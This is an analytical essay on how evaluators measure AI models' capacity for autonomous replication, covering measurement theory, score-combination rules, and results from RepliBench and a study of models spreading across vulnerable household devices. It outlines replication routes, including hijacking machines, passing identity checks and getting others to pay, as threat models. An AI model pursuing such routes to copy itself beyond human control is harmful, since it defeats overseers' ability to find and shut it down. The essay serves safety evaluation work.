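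Temperature is a standard example of a reflective construct. If the water in a bath gets hotter, every thermometer in it reads higher. Warming one thermometer by hand changes its reading but not the temperature of the bath. Socioeconomic status is the usual formative example. *Formative and Reflective Models* (Stenner, Burdick and Stone, 2008) builds it from education, income, occupational prestige and neighbourhood. Someone who finishes four years of college gains status even if her job, income and address stay the same, and a promotion raises her status without adding to her education.

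Stenner and colleagues also describe two ways to measure how well a child reads. One is an ordinary reading test, and the other is a form on which a teacher records facts such as whether the child has repeated a grade, read a book for fun last summer or has a daily newspaper at home. If two or three questions are removed from the test, it still measures reading, though slightly less precisely. Removing that many facts from the form could ruin its predictions and change what it measures.

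### The dispute over formative measurement

Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox did much to make formative measurement respectable in psychology with a 1991 article. They argued that some of the usual rules for a good test, such as that its items should correlate, apply only to reflective measures. One of their examples was life stress, whose indicators were job loss, divorce, recent injury and a death in the family. These events add to a person's stress, but there is no reason to expect someone who has lost a job to have been injured as well.

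In *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007) advised researchers to use reflective measures whenever possible. They worried mainly about *interpretational confounding*, where the meaning a construct acquires in a statistical model differs from the meaning the researcher gave it.

A formative model doesn't contain enough information to determine its weights. *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (Edwards, 2011) explains that the researcher has to add at least two reflective measures, either of the construct itself or of its effects. The statistical procedure then finds the weights that best predict those added measures, so different measures can produce different weights. An index of socioeconomic status fitted to predict health might give income more weight than one fitted to predict voting, even though both have the same name and components.

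Bollen's answer is in the title of his reply, *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator* (2007). If the weights shift when the outcomes change, he thinks the researcher has probably got the structure of the model wrong. Howell and colleagues stood by their conclusions in a rejoinder, *Is Formative Measurement Really Measurement?*

Edwards treated formative measurement as potentially viable when he wrote with Bagozzi, but by 2011 he wanted researchers to abandon it. He objects, among other reasons, that a cause must be distinct from its effect, so education can't be a cause of socioeconomic status if it is part of it. He also objects that formative models treat scores as free of error. A person's reported income is a fallible record of what she earned, and the record itself doesn't raise her status.

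Defenders of formative measurement now seem to be outnumbered. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) subtitled their defence of it "A Minority Report", and Guyon (2018), in *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, says it is generally rejected and counts them among a few exceptions. Guyon argues that a psychological attribute must show itself in some way. He regards something that has ingredients but no manifestations of its own as an index.

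Some of the disagreement comes from using one word for different things. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, separate causal indicators, which affect a variable distinct from them, from composite indicators, which make up the variable. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, makes this distinction practical by asking whether the construct exists independently of the list of indicators and the rule for weighting them. If so, the researcher needs the term ζ for the causes she has left out. Otherwise, the construct is a composite, and the list and weights fully determine its value.

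Edwards seems right that scores don't cause anything of interest. Bollen and Bauldry's distinction answers the complaint about parts and wholes for constructs that really are separate from their causes. Neither side thinks researchers can discover what a construct means from the scores alone. Kruasom finds broad agreement across the rival traditions that researchers have to decide what it means before they estimate anything.

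### Which kind of construct is replication?

The ability to replicate is more like socioeconomic status than temperature, because it can increase when one component improves and the others don't. Suppose a developer trains an agent to fill in sign-up forms and changes nothing else. If forms were what stopped it from renting servers, the agent is now closer to being able to replicate. Similarly, an agent can get closer by learning to earn money without getting any better at installing software.

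Kruasom's question has different answers for ARA and for replication in the ordinary sense. ARA, as METR defined it, is a composite. Being capable of ARA consists of being able to do the things on the list, and the construct wouldn't exist without the list. Replication in the ordinary sense is an event, and whether copies of a system keep running without human help doesn't depend on any list. It passes Guyon's test because it has manifestations of its own, and the listed abilities help cause it.

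Edwards's objection to treating scores as causes still applies. A mark of "completed" on the GPT-J task doesn't help a copy run, though the ability behind the mark might. Edwards and Bagozzi discuss a similar case, a 43-item questionnaire on stressful life events that some researchers read as reflecting stress and others as causing it. They reject both readings. An event such as a divorce disrupts a person's life and also leads her to tick the box, so the score and the disruption are related because they share a cause.

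A better model of replication therefore has two levels, like one that Edwards recommends as a replacement for formative measurement:

xᵢⱼ = λᵢⱼξᵢ + δᵢⱼ

η = γ₁ξ₁ + γ₂ξ₂ + … + ζ

The first equation is reflective. Each ξᵢ is a component ability, such as installing software, and it causes the scores xᵢⱼ on several tests of that ability. The second is formative, meaning that the abilities together produce the capacity to replicate, η. The weighted sum is only a placeholder, because METR's definition requires all of the abilities, and in a sum, strength in one could make up for weakness in another.

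An evaluator can work on the first equation without a threat model. She needs several tests of each ability, because a single score can't separate the ability from error, and the pilot's one attempt per task is far from enough. But she needs the threat model to decide which abilities belong in the second equation and how to weight them. Sociologists can estimate their weights from outcomes, though critics distrust the results. Nobody has a collection of replicating systems from which to estimate the weights for replication. The term ζ contains every route and obstacle missing from the list, and component scores alone don't show how large it is.

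### Correlations and missing parts

In a reflective model, the scores should correlate because they have a common cause. If the variables are standardised and the errors are independent, the expected correlation between two scores is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give an expected correlation of 0.56. If scores on several tests meant to measure the ability to install software hardly correlate, some of them are probably poor tests.

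A formative model doesn't predict that scores on its components will correlate, so a lack of correlation isn't a reason for evaluators to reject a set of components. For example, an agent that is excellent at installing software and very bad at earning money is not evidence against METR's list, because nothing in the list implies that the two abilities go together.

High correlations wouldn't show that the components belong together either. Stenner and colleagues describe a 1979 study that applied the Rasch model, which estimates ability and difficulty together, to the records of 490 people on parole. The nine items included having a high school diploma, having no history of opiate use and planning to live with a spouse or children. The data appeared to fit the model overall, although a stricter check found some items unstable. The researchers suggested that the items measured an ability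 to complete parole without violations. Stenner and colleagues think the result was more likely a composite of background facts. They argue that Rasch models describe associations, which can't show the direction of causation.

AI evaluation scores could correlate for reasons that have little to do with replication. If several tasks require the same web browser and the scaffold handles it badly, agents will fail all of them.

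An evaluator who trusts correlations too much may end up measuring something other than replication. Kruasom uses the term *construct drift* for what happens when researchers remove indicators that correlate weakly with the rest but keep the original name. Suppose an evaluator finds that earning money correlates poorly with installing models, writing scaffolds and restarting processes, and drops it from the suite. The remaining scores will look more consistent, but she will be testing systems administration and still calling it replication.

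Dropping a component from a composite always changes what the composite measures. An agent that can run only on hijacked or donated machines could count as capable of ARA only if the composite doesn't require earning money. Two teams that disagree about whether to include this requirement could agree on every mark in the pilot and still be measuring different constructs.

A composite score can even change its meaning while its list of components stays the same. Edwards points out that the component whose scores vary most tends to dominate the total. If the agents in one group differ widely in their ability to install software but all earn nothing, ranking them by total score amounts to ranking them by installation. If the agents in a later group can all install software but differ in what they earn, the same total ranks them by earnings. A graph of total scores across both groups would not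 show this change.

### Could one general ability cause all the scores?

Someone might object that this gives the list of components too much importance. Perhaps agents that are good at installing software, earning money and changing strategy are good at all three because they are more capable in general. The scores would then all measure one ability. An evaluator could replace any task with another of similar difficulty, and it would hardly matter which threat model had suggested the tasks.

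Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, wants evaluators to look for causes of this kind. He contrasts reporting the percentage of mazes an agent solves with estimating the largest maze it can reliably solve. The percentage changes with the mazes in the test, but the underlying capability shouldn't. Burden doesn't say that only one such capability exists, and he warns that each proposed one needs evidence that it is real and predicts something. Researchers on human intelligence have mostly used reflective models too. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* suggests this is partly because abilities intuitively seem to work that way, and argues that researchers should test this assumption.

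A general ability and a formative construct are compatible. General ability might improve every component, and the components might still combine to make replication possible:

general ability → component abilities → replication

If the general-ability view is right, the scores will correlate and a strong general score will be a warning sign. Gaps in the task list will also matter less, because high scores on the listed tasks are some evidence about abilities the threat model has missed, such as hijacking. The size of this advantage depends on how much of the variation in scores a general factor explains.

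But the evaluator still has to say how much general ability is enough, which depends on how difficult the hardest necessary step is. She also has to consider agents with uneven abilities. A developer might deliberately train a very capable model to be bad at breaking into computers, or a website might reject every account that an otherwise competent agent tries to open. If the agent can't get past a necessary step, strength elsewhere won't help. Kruasom makes a similar point about organisations. Technological, managerial and learning capabilities may be signs of one general capability, or they may be resources that can't substitute for each other, and a diagram of the model can look the same in both cases.

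To help distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could train an agent on one component and see whether its scores on the others change. If those scores stay the same but the agent gets further in an end-to-end test, the component contributes something of its own. The pilot's comparison of two versions of GPT-4 can't show whether a component does this, because OpenAI's general fine-tuning may have changed many abilities at once.

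### How deeply the threat model enters

Under Sneed's criterion, a quantity is theoretical relative to a theory if every way of measuring it presupposes that theory. The ability to install GPT-J, one component of ARA, isn't theoretical relative to METR's threat model, because an evaluator can test it by sending prompts to a server. ARA itself is theoretical relative to METR's account, since nobody can measure whether an agent can do everything on METR's list of components without using that list.

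Replication itself is not theoretical in this sense, because counting the copies of a system that keep running doesn't presuppose any account of how they got there. Evaluators could therefore measure replication without a threat model. But the measurement that depends least on one is releasing an agent and counting its copies, which evaluators have good reasons not to do. A closed end-to-end test still counts copies, but its designers rely on a threat model to decide which obstacles to include.

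The three grades of dependence similarly distinguish the component from the composite. For installing GPT-J, the threat model determines only what to measure, while for the composite it also determines how to interpret the results. The evaluator uses it to turn marks into a verdict, so if the threat model is wrong, the verdict can be wrong even when every mark is right.

This second kind of dependence is less of a problem if evaluators publish the component results separately, as the pilot did. Someone with a different threat model can then reinterpret those results, though they can't recover results for tasks that nobody ran. The third and damaging kind, in which the theory guarantees the result, appears only if an evaluator refuses to count anything outside the list as replication.

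### Defining replication as whatever the suite measures

An evaluator could try to avoid all of these questions by defining the ability to replicate as whatever her suite of tasks measures. She would be relying on *operationalism*, the view that a concept means no more than the operations by which we measure it. This view goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman and his 1927 book *The Logic of Modern Physics*. Edwards and Bagozzi recall that some psychologists once defined intelligence as whatever the Stanford-Binet test measures.

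This would close the gap between the score and the construct. The list of components couldn't be incomplete, because there would be nothing else for it to cover, and the weights couldn't be wrong either. Bridgman had a good reason to be this strict. Einstein had shown that physicists were mistaken to assume they knew what "simultaneous" meant for distant events without saying how to measure it. "Capable of replicating" is vague enough to benefit from some of the same strictness.

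But the strict version has awkward consequences. Bridgman accepted that measuring length with a ruler and measuring it with light involve different concepts, even if both are called length. By the same reasoning, each suite of replication tasks would define its own ability. An evaluator who added a task on hijacking couldn't claim to have improved the old test, because the new one would measure a different ability. Nor would opposite results from two suites on the same agent contradict each other, since each result would be about a different ability.

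The definition would also disconnect the test from the risk. Redefining the word doesn't affect whether anyone could find all the copies and switch them off. Burden argues that evaluators test systems to predict what they will do outside the test. If "can't replicate" means only "scored below the threshold on this suite", it doesn't predict what an agent would do on the internet. To predict that, the evaluator needs an argument connecting the suite to events outside it, which brings back the threat model she was trying to avoid.

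Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, comes close to operationalism when he writes that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales that researchers choose. This is hard to dispute as a description of current practice. But Perrier also wants measurements to represent something. On one account he uses, a capability scale gives one system at least as high a number as another exactly when the first system is at least as capable. The numbers can violate this condition only if "at least as capable" means something other than "scores at least as high". Otherwise every test suite satisfies it, including one made of irrelevant tasks.

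Defining something by decree is sometimes reasonable. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* calls formative models "measurement by fiat" and gives professional accreditation as an example. A professional body can set the criteria for accreditation, and anyone who meets them is accredited. A developer can likewise decide that a certain score on a test suite triggers stricter security, and everyone can check whether a model has reached it. But the developer still needs other evidence to claim that a model below that score couldn't replicate.

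## How do component scores add up to a verdict on the whole?

Testing the components of replication gives an evaluator a list of success rates, but a developer deciding on security measures wants to know whether the model can replicate. The evaluator needs a rule for combining the rates, and any such rule is a theory of how the components work together. Jo and Wilson (2026) make this point about AI benchmarks in general in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, arguing that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed something about what being capable means.

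A hypothetical agent has to do four things to keep a copy of itself running. It rents a server in 90% of its attempts, installs a model in 80%, gets the model to restart after a crash in 60%, and earns enough to pay the next bill in 30%. These numbers are invented, and we assume for now that the evaluator knows them exactly.

### Average, minimum and product

The *average* of the four rates is 0.65. Jo and Wilson trace this way of scoring to *classical test theory*, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error and every question counts equally. They think nearly all current AI evaluations rely on it. Averaging makes sense when the tasks are interchangeable samples of one ability, like a list of sums. But here 0.65 is only the chance that the agent succeeds at a part picked at random. Averaging also lets a high score on installation offset a low score on paying bills, although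 a cloud provider will still require payment.

The average also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the work. Suppose she splits renting a server into three steps, each with a success rate of about 0.965, so that the agent's success rate for all three together is still 0.9. Her six parts now average 0.77, although the agent hasn't changed.

The *minimum* is 0.3, the success rate for paying the bill, which is the weakest part. An evaluator who uses it as the success rate of the whole assumes that whenever the agent pays the bill, it also succeeds at every other part.

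The *product* is the right rule if the agent needs every part and success at one part doesn't change the odds at another:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.13

Out of 100 attempts, 90 get a server, 72 get a model running on it, 43 survive a crash and 13 pay the bill. Splitting the first part into three steps doesn't change this result, because the three rates multiply to 0.9.

The average and the minimum belong to one family of rules, which Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses to vary how far strengths can offset weaknesses. For n scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p, the *generalised mean* is

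Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which for four parts is the fourth root of the product of their scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. For our agent, the four values are 0.65, 0.60, 0.54 and 0.30.

Fourati applied the family to another group's published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten cognitive domains, such as mathematics and working memory. The ordinary average is 27% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-5. The geometric mean is 0% for GPT-4 and 16% for GPT-5, and the harmonic mean is 0% for both. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, so its geometric mean should strictly be zero too. It is 16% only because Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth to keep the formula from collapsing. A replacement a thousand times smaller would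 have given about 8%.

Fourati avoids choosing a single exponent p by averaging the results for all values between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. This is a reasonable way to penalise uneven abilities, but it still requires choosing a range.

### Skills an agent needs and skills that can replace each other

Educational testers can state a theory of this kind more explicitly. In a *cognitive diagnostic model*, a person either has a skill or lacks it, and each task requires certain skills. In Jo and Wilson's example, the sum 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction.

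Let S_jk be 1 if agent j has skill k and 0 if it doesn't, and let Q_ik be 1 if task i calls for skill k and 0 if it doesn't. The *AND rule*, known as DINA, is

η_ij = ∏ₖ S_jk^Q_ik

The result η_ij is 1 if the agent has every skill the task calls for, and 0 if it lacks even one. Skills that the task doesn't call for have an exponent of 0, so they drop out. The *OR rule*, known as DINO, is

η_ij = 1 − ∏ₖ (1 − S_jk)^Q_ik

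This is 1 if the agent has at least one of the listed skills, which suits a task with several alternative solutions.

Neither rule predicts performance perfectly, so the model includes two kinds of exception. An agent that satisfies the rule (η = 1) still fails with probability sᵢ, the *slip*, perhaps because it mistypes a command, so its chance of success is 1 − sᵢ. An agent that doesn't satisfy the rule (η = 0) still succeeds with probability gᵢ, the *guess*, by luck or a shortcut.

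Suppose an evaluator treats replication as one task that requires METR's four abilities under the AND rule, with a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.05. An agent with all four abilities then succeeds 90% of the time, while an agent missing any of them succeeds 5% of the time, whether it has three or none. On this theory, learning a third ability doesn't raise an agent's current chance of replicating, although it leaves only one ability to learn.

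The OR rule would be absurd for METR's list as a whole, because nobody thinks that an agent can replicate just by being good at earning money. But it fits some of the parts. An evaluator who thinks that a system might hijack computers instead of renting them needs a mixture of the two rules:

η = S_install × S_adapt × [1 − (1 − S_earn × S_rent)(1 − S_hijack)]

An agent that can install itself, adapt and hijack machines but can't earn anything gets 1 under this formula and 0 under METR's list.

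These rules also affect what an evaluator can infer about the parts from a result on a larger task. Suppose a task involves two skills, renting and installing. Before testing, she thinks the agent has an independent 50% chance of having each skill, and she uses the same slip and guess values as before. If the agent fails, the probability that it can install software falls to 36% under the AND rule, since lacking the other skill would also explain the failure, and to 16% under the OR rule, because an agent with either skill should have succeeded. If the agent passes, the probability rises to 90% under the AND rule but only to 65% under the OR rule.

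### Retries and second routes

The product of 0.13 assumes that the agent gets one try at each part, but software can usually try again. If the agent gets three independent tries at a part with success rate p, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − p)³. The four rates then become 0.999, 0.992, 0.936 and 0.657, and their product rises to about 0.61, which makes the agent more likely than not to replicate.

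This calculation assumes that an agent that fails a step keeps its earlier progress and can try that step again. If each failure sent it back to the beginning, three tries would mean three complete runs, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − (1 − 0.13)³, or about 0.34. Component tests don't cover the facts about the world that determine which figure is more accurate. An agent that fails to install a model may still have its server and its money, but if the cloud provider notices something odd and closes the account, the agent has to start over.

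Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show how much this matters when an agent fails every test. They consider tasks with milestones in a fixed order. An evaluator sets up the situation at the start of each milestone and runs the agent from there a few times. If every run fails, they call the record a *clean sheet*. In one example, an agent has failed all ten runs at each of four milestones, and the evaluator wants to be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%.

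Forty failures don't show that the success rates are zero. An agent that succeeded at each milestone about 8.8% of the time would still have a 2.5% chance of failing forty times in a row (0.912⁴⁰ ≈ 0.025), so an evaluator can't rule out a rate that high. At that rate, the probability of four successes in a row would be about 0.00006.

If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs those four successes in a row. In 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt, a run of four could end in 166 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most 166 × 0.00006, or about 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes can come anywhere, and its chance of getting them is about 0.8% after ten attempts and above 1% after eleven. The same forty failures therefore support the same safety claim for 169 attempts on the theory that failure erases progress, but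 for only ten on the theory that the agent keeps it.

The gap in risk between an agent that keeps its progress after a failure and one that loses it widens with more attempts. While the risk is small, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles it if failures erase everything, but multiplies it by about sixteen if there are four milestones and progress is kept.

A second way to complete a part can matter as much as retries. Suppose the agent can also persuade someone else to pay its bill, and this succeeds with probability 0.6, independently of whether the agent earns the money. It then fails the last part only if both methods fail, which has probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The success rate for that part rises from 0.3 to 0.72, and the single-try product rises from 0.13 to about 0.31. An evaluator who didn't think of the second method would report 0.13, even if her tests and arithmetic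 were correct.

### When the parts succeed and fail together

Multiplying the rates is valid only if the parts are independent, which can't be determined from the rates alone. Kreinovich and Baral (2016), in *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic*, give an example with two events that each have a probability of 0.5. If the events are independent, the probability of both is 0.25. If they always happen together, it is 0.5, and if one happens only when the other doesn't, it is 0.

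Many things can make an agent succeed or fail at several parts together, such as a shared web browser or the wording of a prompt. Jo and Wilson compared models' accuracy on benchmark questions with their accuracy on rewordings of the same questions, and found differences of up to 15 percentage points for some models and tasks. An agent given the same awkward instructions in all four parts may do worse on all of them.

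Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the agent succeeds at everything if some hidden condition holds, which happens with probability r, and fails at everything otherwise. For example, every web service might accept the agent's false identity, or every one might reject it. Tests of two milestones, each from a fresh start, would show a success rate of r for both. If r = 0.1, multiplying the two rates gives a 1% chance of passing both, but the actual chance is 10%. Retries don't help in this case, because later tries fail for the same reason as the first.

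Dependence can also work the other way. If the agent has a fixed amount of money or time, a difficult installation leaves less of it for earning the next month's rent.

An evaluator who knows nothing about the dependence can still put limits on the whole. These are the *Fréchet bounds*, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, and they take only a few lines to derive. The agent can't complete all the parts more often than it completes the hardest one, so joint success is at most the smallest rate. For the lower limit, she looks at the failures. Part i fails with probability 1 − pᵢ, and the share of runs with at least one failure is largest when the failures never overlap. It can't exceed the sum of the separate failure rates, so joint success is at least 1 minus that sum. With n parts, this gives

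max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ joint success ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

Our agent's failure rates add up to 1.4, so every run could fail, and joint success lies between 0 and 0.3. If all four success rates were 0.9, between 10% and 40% of runs would fail, and joint success would lie between 0.6 and 0.9.

Kreinovich and Baral note that every value between the bounds is possible for some pattern of dependence. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) likewise describes the bounds as the best possible given only the separate rates. Narrowing them requires more information, such as how often the agent fails two particular parts in the same run.

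The upper bound is often more useful than the lower one. If an agent succeeds at one necessary part only 2% of the time, it can't complete the whole in one try more than 2% of the time, however the parts depend on each other. A high lower bound is much harder to get, and the bound weakens as the list of parts grows. With twelve parts at 0.9 each, the lower bound is 0, the product is 0.28 and the upper bound is 0.9. This fits the reasoning in METR's pilot, where failure on the tasks was better evidence against replication than success would have been for it.

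But the upper bound holds only if the part is necessary. For alternative routes, *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) puts the chance that at least one succeeds between the highest single rate and the sum of the rates, capped at 1. If the agent had a second way to pay the bill, with a success rate of 0.6, its overall rate for paying the bill could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. The upper bound on the whole would then rise from 0.3 to 0.6, the rate for restarting after a crash.

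Salako also derives bounds for rules that fall between AND and OR, such as succeeding at three or more of four parts. METR's definition of ARA is ambiguous and could be read as such a rule. For our agent, the chance of succeeding at three or more parts is between 0.3 and 0.85, and the chance of succeeding at all four is between 0 and 0.3. These ranges overlap only at 0.3, so in this example the reading of the definition matters more than the evaluator's uncertainty about dependence.

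Evaluators sometimes multiply component scores without checking for dependence, even when they assess their own methods. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) proposes that the validity of an agent evaluation is at most the product of three figures, for how well it generates tasks, simulates users and judges results. If these steps keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, at most 42% survives. Caban acknowledges that this is a conceptual model that relies on independence, not a proved theorem. If the three figures behave like success rates, 42% isn't an upper limit, because the flaws might fall on the same tasks and the Fréchet bounds allow anything from 25% to 70%.

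### From isolated tests to a sequence

Even the Fréchet bounds depend on the agent doing as well at each part in a full run as it did when tested on that part alone. In a component test, the evaluator prepares the starting point, as METR did in its pilot by providing a ready-made Amazon account. In a full run, the agent starts each part from the state it left after the previous ones. It might have rented a server with too little memory, lost a password or filled its working notes with old error messages.

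If all four rates are 0.9 in isolation but fall to 0.7 in sequence, the lower bound drops from 0.6 to 0, and the agent might complete far fewer than 60% of its runs. Testing the parts in isolation can also underestimate the agent. An agent that has just set up a server knows how it is configured, and may find the installation easier than an agent working on an unfamiliar machine.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their version of this the *transport assumption*. They require the success rate from a prepared state to be at least as high as the rate in deployment, whatever has happened earlier in the run. Meeting this requirement on average isn't enough, as the example with the hidden condition shows. They also require that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route. They state that failing every component test doesn't support the transport assumption, because the evaluator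 never observes the agent in the situations it would reach by itself.

Evaluators who run the whole task still need the combination rule to interpret a disappointing result. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which an agent builds the highest tower it can from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. A separate test measures how accurately the agent estimates the height of one block. From scores like this, the paper predicts how well the agent would do on the whole task if it made full use of its abilities, and compares the prediction with its actual performance. Evaluators can read a shortfall as a sign that the agent isn't fully applying itself to the goal, but the shortfall alone doesn't rule out that the prediction rule is wrong or that estimating heights is harder in the middle of a longer task.

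### The same answers under four theories

Jo and Wilson used seven small open models to test how much the choice of theory matters. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between one and seven billion parameters. They answered questions from eight tasks. Four were simple word puzzles, such as finding a rhyme or deciding which of two words has more letters. In the other four, the models had to judge causes, recommend films, check whether arguments were valid and spot sarcasm. Each question came in about twenty wordings.

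Jo and Wilson then analysed the answers under four theories. The first was the plain average. The second was *item response theory*, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. The third was a cognitive diagnostic model with the AND rule, and the fourth was a *Bayesian network*, in which having one skill can affect the chance of having another. For the last two, they had to decide which skills each task needs.

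Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but their results sometimes differed on how good a model was at different tasks. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on a word puzzle as on spotting sarcasm, yet item response theory gave it a lower ability score for sarcasm because the word puzzle questions were harder.

The two analyses differed more on social reasoning. Both used the same answers, but the Bayesian network gave the evaluated models markedly higher scores for this skill than the diagnostic model did. Many of the evaluated models had recommended films badly, and the diagnostic model could account for this only by lowering their social reasoning scores. The Bayesian network included an additional skill, world knowledge, which affected both film recommendations and judgments about causes. It could therefore attribute more of the bad recommendations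 to a lack of world knowledge, and the evaluated models' better results on sarcasm kept their social reasoning scores up.

This experiment shows that adding one plausible skill to the theory can change the score for another skill without any new answers. It doesn't show which estimate is correct, because Jo and Wilson had no separate measure of social reasoning to compare the estimates with. It also doesn't isolate the effect of using an AND rule instead of an OR rule, because they didn't fit a model with the OR rule, and the Bayesian network differed from the diagnostic model in several ways.

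The same thing could easily happen with replication. If an evaluator's list leaves out browser use, she may attribute agents' failures on websites to a poor ability to get resources, and expect the danger to be further away than it is.

### Writing the theory down

Jo and Wilson don't claim that any of these theories is the best. They want evaluators to state their choice and defend it, and they offer a short *Evaluation Card* with four headings for the purpose. An evaluator of autonomous replication might fill it in like this:

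1. **Meaning of capability.** The card asks what a higher score should mean. It could be the chance that a single run succeeds, the chance that at least one of a thousand copies succeeds, or the number of abilities that the agent has.
2. **Task or domain structure.** Here the evaluator states which abilities each task needs, which of them the agent can't do without, and which can replace each other.
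3. **Sources of systematic variation.** She lists what she varied and averaged over, such as the wording of the instructions, and what she held fixed, such as the scaffold, the number of tries and the accounts she supplied.
4. **Robustness checks.** She repeats the analysis under other plausible theories and tries to explain any differences.

The fourth heading is the most useful for our agent. Someone who reported only the 0.13 wouldn't tell a developer that the figure is 0.61 with three tries at each part. Recalculating takes almost no work once the evaluator has the separate rates. It can't reveal a route that nobody has thought of, but it shows readers which assumptions the verdict depends on.

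Jo and Wilson consider the objection that all this demands too much of benchmarks. On this view, a benchmark is an engineering heuristic meant to help developers improve their models quickly, and an average is popular because everyone can compute and understand it. Some vagueness about what it measures is acceptable, as long as the number tends to go up when models get better in practice.

They reply that heuristic benchmarks are legitimate, but that their users still make assumptions about which score differences matter and which are noise. Stating those assumptions needn't slow anyone down, and it helps when people later use the scores for a purpose the benchmark's designers didn't have in mind.

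If a new version of an agent does at least as well as the old one on every part, it will rank at least as high overall whether the scores are combined by average, minimum, product, or an AND or OR rule. A developer who only wants to know whether last week's change helped may then not need a theory of how the parts combine.

The trouble starts when each agent is better at something. Compare the agent from our example with a more even one that succeeds 0.6 of the time at every part:

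| How the evaluator combines the four parts | Uneven agent (0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3) | Even agent (0.6 at each part) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Product, three tries at each part | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Product, second route to the last part | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The uneven agent has the higher average score and the even agent has the higher minimum, but the products of their scores are equal. Allowing retries favours the even agent, because the uneven one still fails the last part about a third of the time after three tries. Adding a second way to pay the bill favours the uneven agent, because paying is the one part it does badly. So even to judge which of these two agents is more dangerous, a developer has to decide whether an agent can fail and try again with little consequence, and whether someone else might pay the bill.

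## Does success on the parts predict success on the whole?

Any rule for combining component scores predicts how an agent will do on the whole task, and evaluators can check that prediction by giving the same agent the whole task. Evaluators studying replication have rarely published detailed component and whole-task results for the same models. Researchers in cybersecurity and laboratory biology have more of these paired results, which suggest that component scores can make a system look closer to success or further from it than it is, depending on how evaluators combine them.

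### Two years of component scores

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tracks replication with a set of 20 component tests called RepliBench. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the trend for 11 of them. They cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping hold of it over time. In one task the agent has to buy computing power from a cloud provider, and in another it has to pass the identity checks that financial services require of customers.

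The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these 11 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model, so a lucky run matters much less here than in METR's pilot, where each agent had one attempt.

The Trends Report defines self-replication as a model creating copies of itself without an explicit prompt to do so. The tests can't show whether a model would replicate unprompted, because the evaluators assign the tasks. AISI says it has no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

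AISI also compared the stages, using the five models with the highest scores in the third quarter of 2025. The models did best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep their access. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* lists "accessing a new computing resource" among the models' difficulties, which could easily mislead a reader because the models were good at buying the resource.

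Since these are separate tests, mistakes on earlier stages can't explain the lower scores on the late ones. Either the late stages are themselves harder for the models, or AISI's tests of them are more demanding.

An average of 60% on the parts doesn't show how often an agent would complete the whole. An agent that always succeeded at the early stages and never at the last one could average more than 60% but would never replicate. The models AISI tested showed a less extreme version of this pattern, so their average probably overstates their ability to replicate.

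AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score on the component tasks would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate. The tasks are simplified versions of real-world ones, and in the real world a model would also need to complete several in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI judged in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed under those conditions. The judgment is reasonable, but AISI didn't publish a success rate for the whole sequence alongside the component scores, so readers can't compare the two.

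The component scores may also be too low. AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do. In its cyber tests, two weeks of work on one agent's tools and instructions raised its success rate on a set of practice tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, with the same underlying model. The replication scores may therefore understate how well an agent could do each part with better tools and instructions, while overstating how well it would do the whole task.

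All of these results are more than a year old, and newer models would probably score higher.

### Small models on household devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, Zhou and Freeman had models attempt both the steps of self-replication and the full sequence. They considered a route in which a model spreads across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. The model has to find a vulnerable device, copy itself there, get itself running and continue from the new device.

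Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. One model with nine billion parameters did very well at a single stage, getting a model to run on eight of the nine hardware types in the study. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests.

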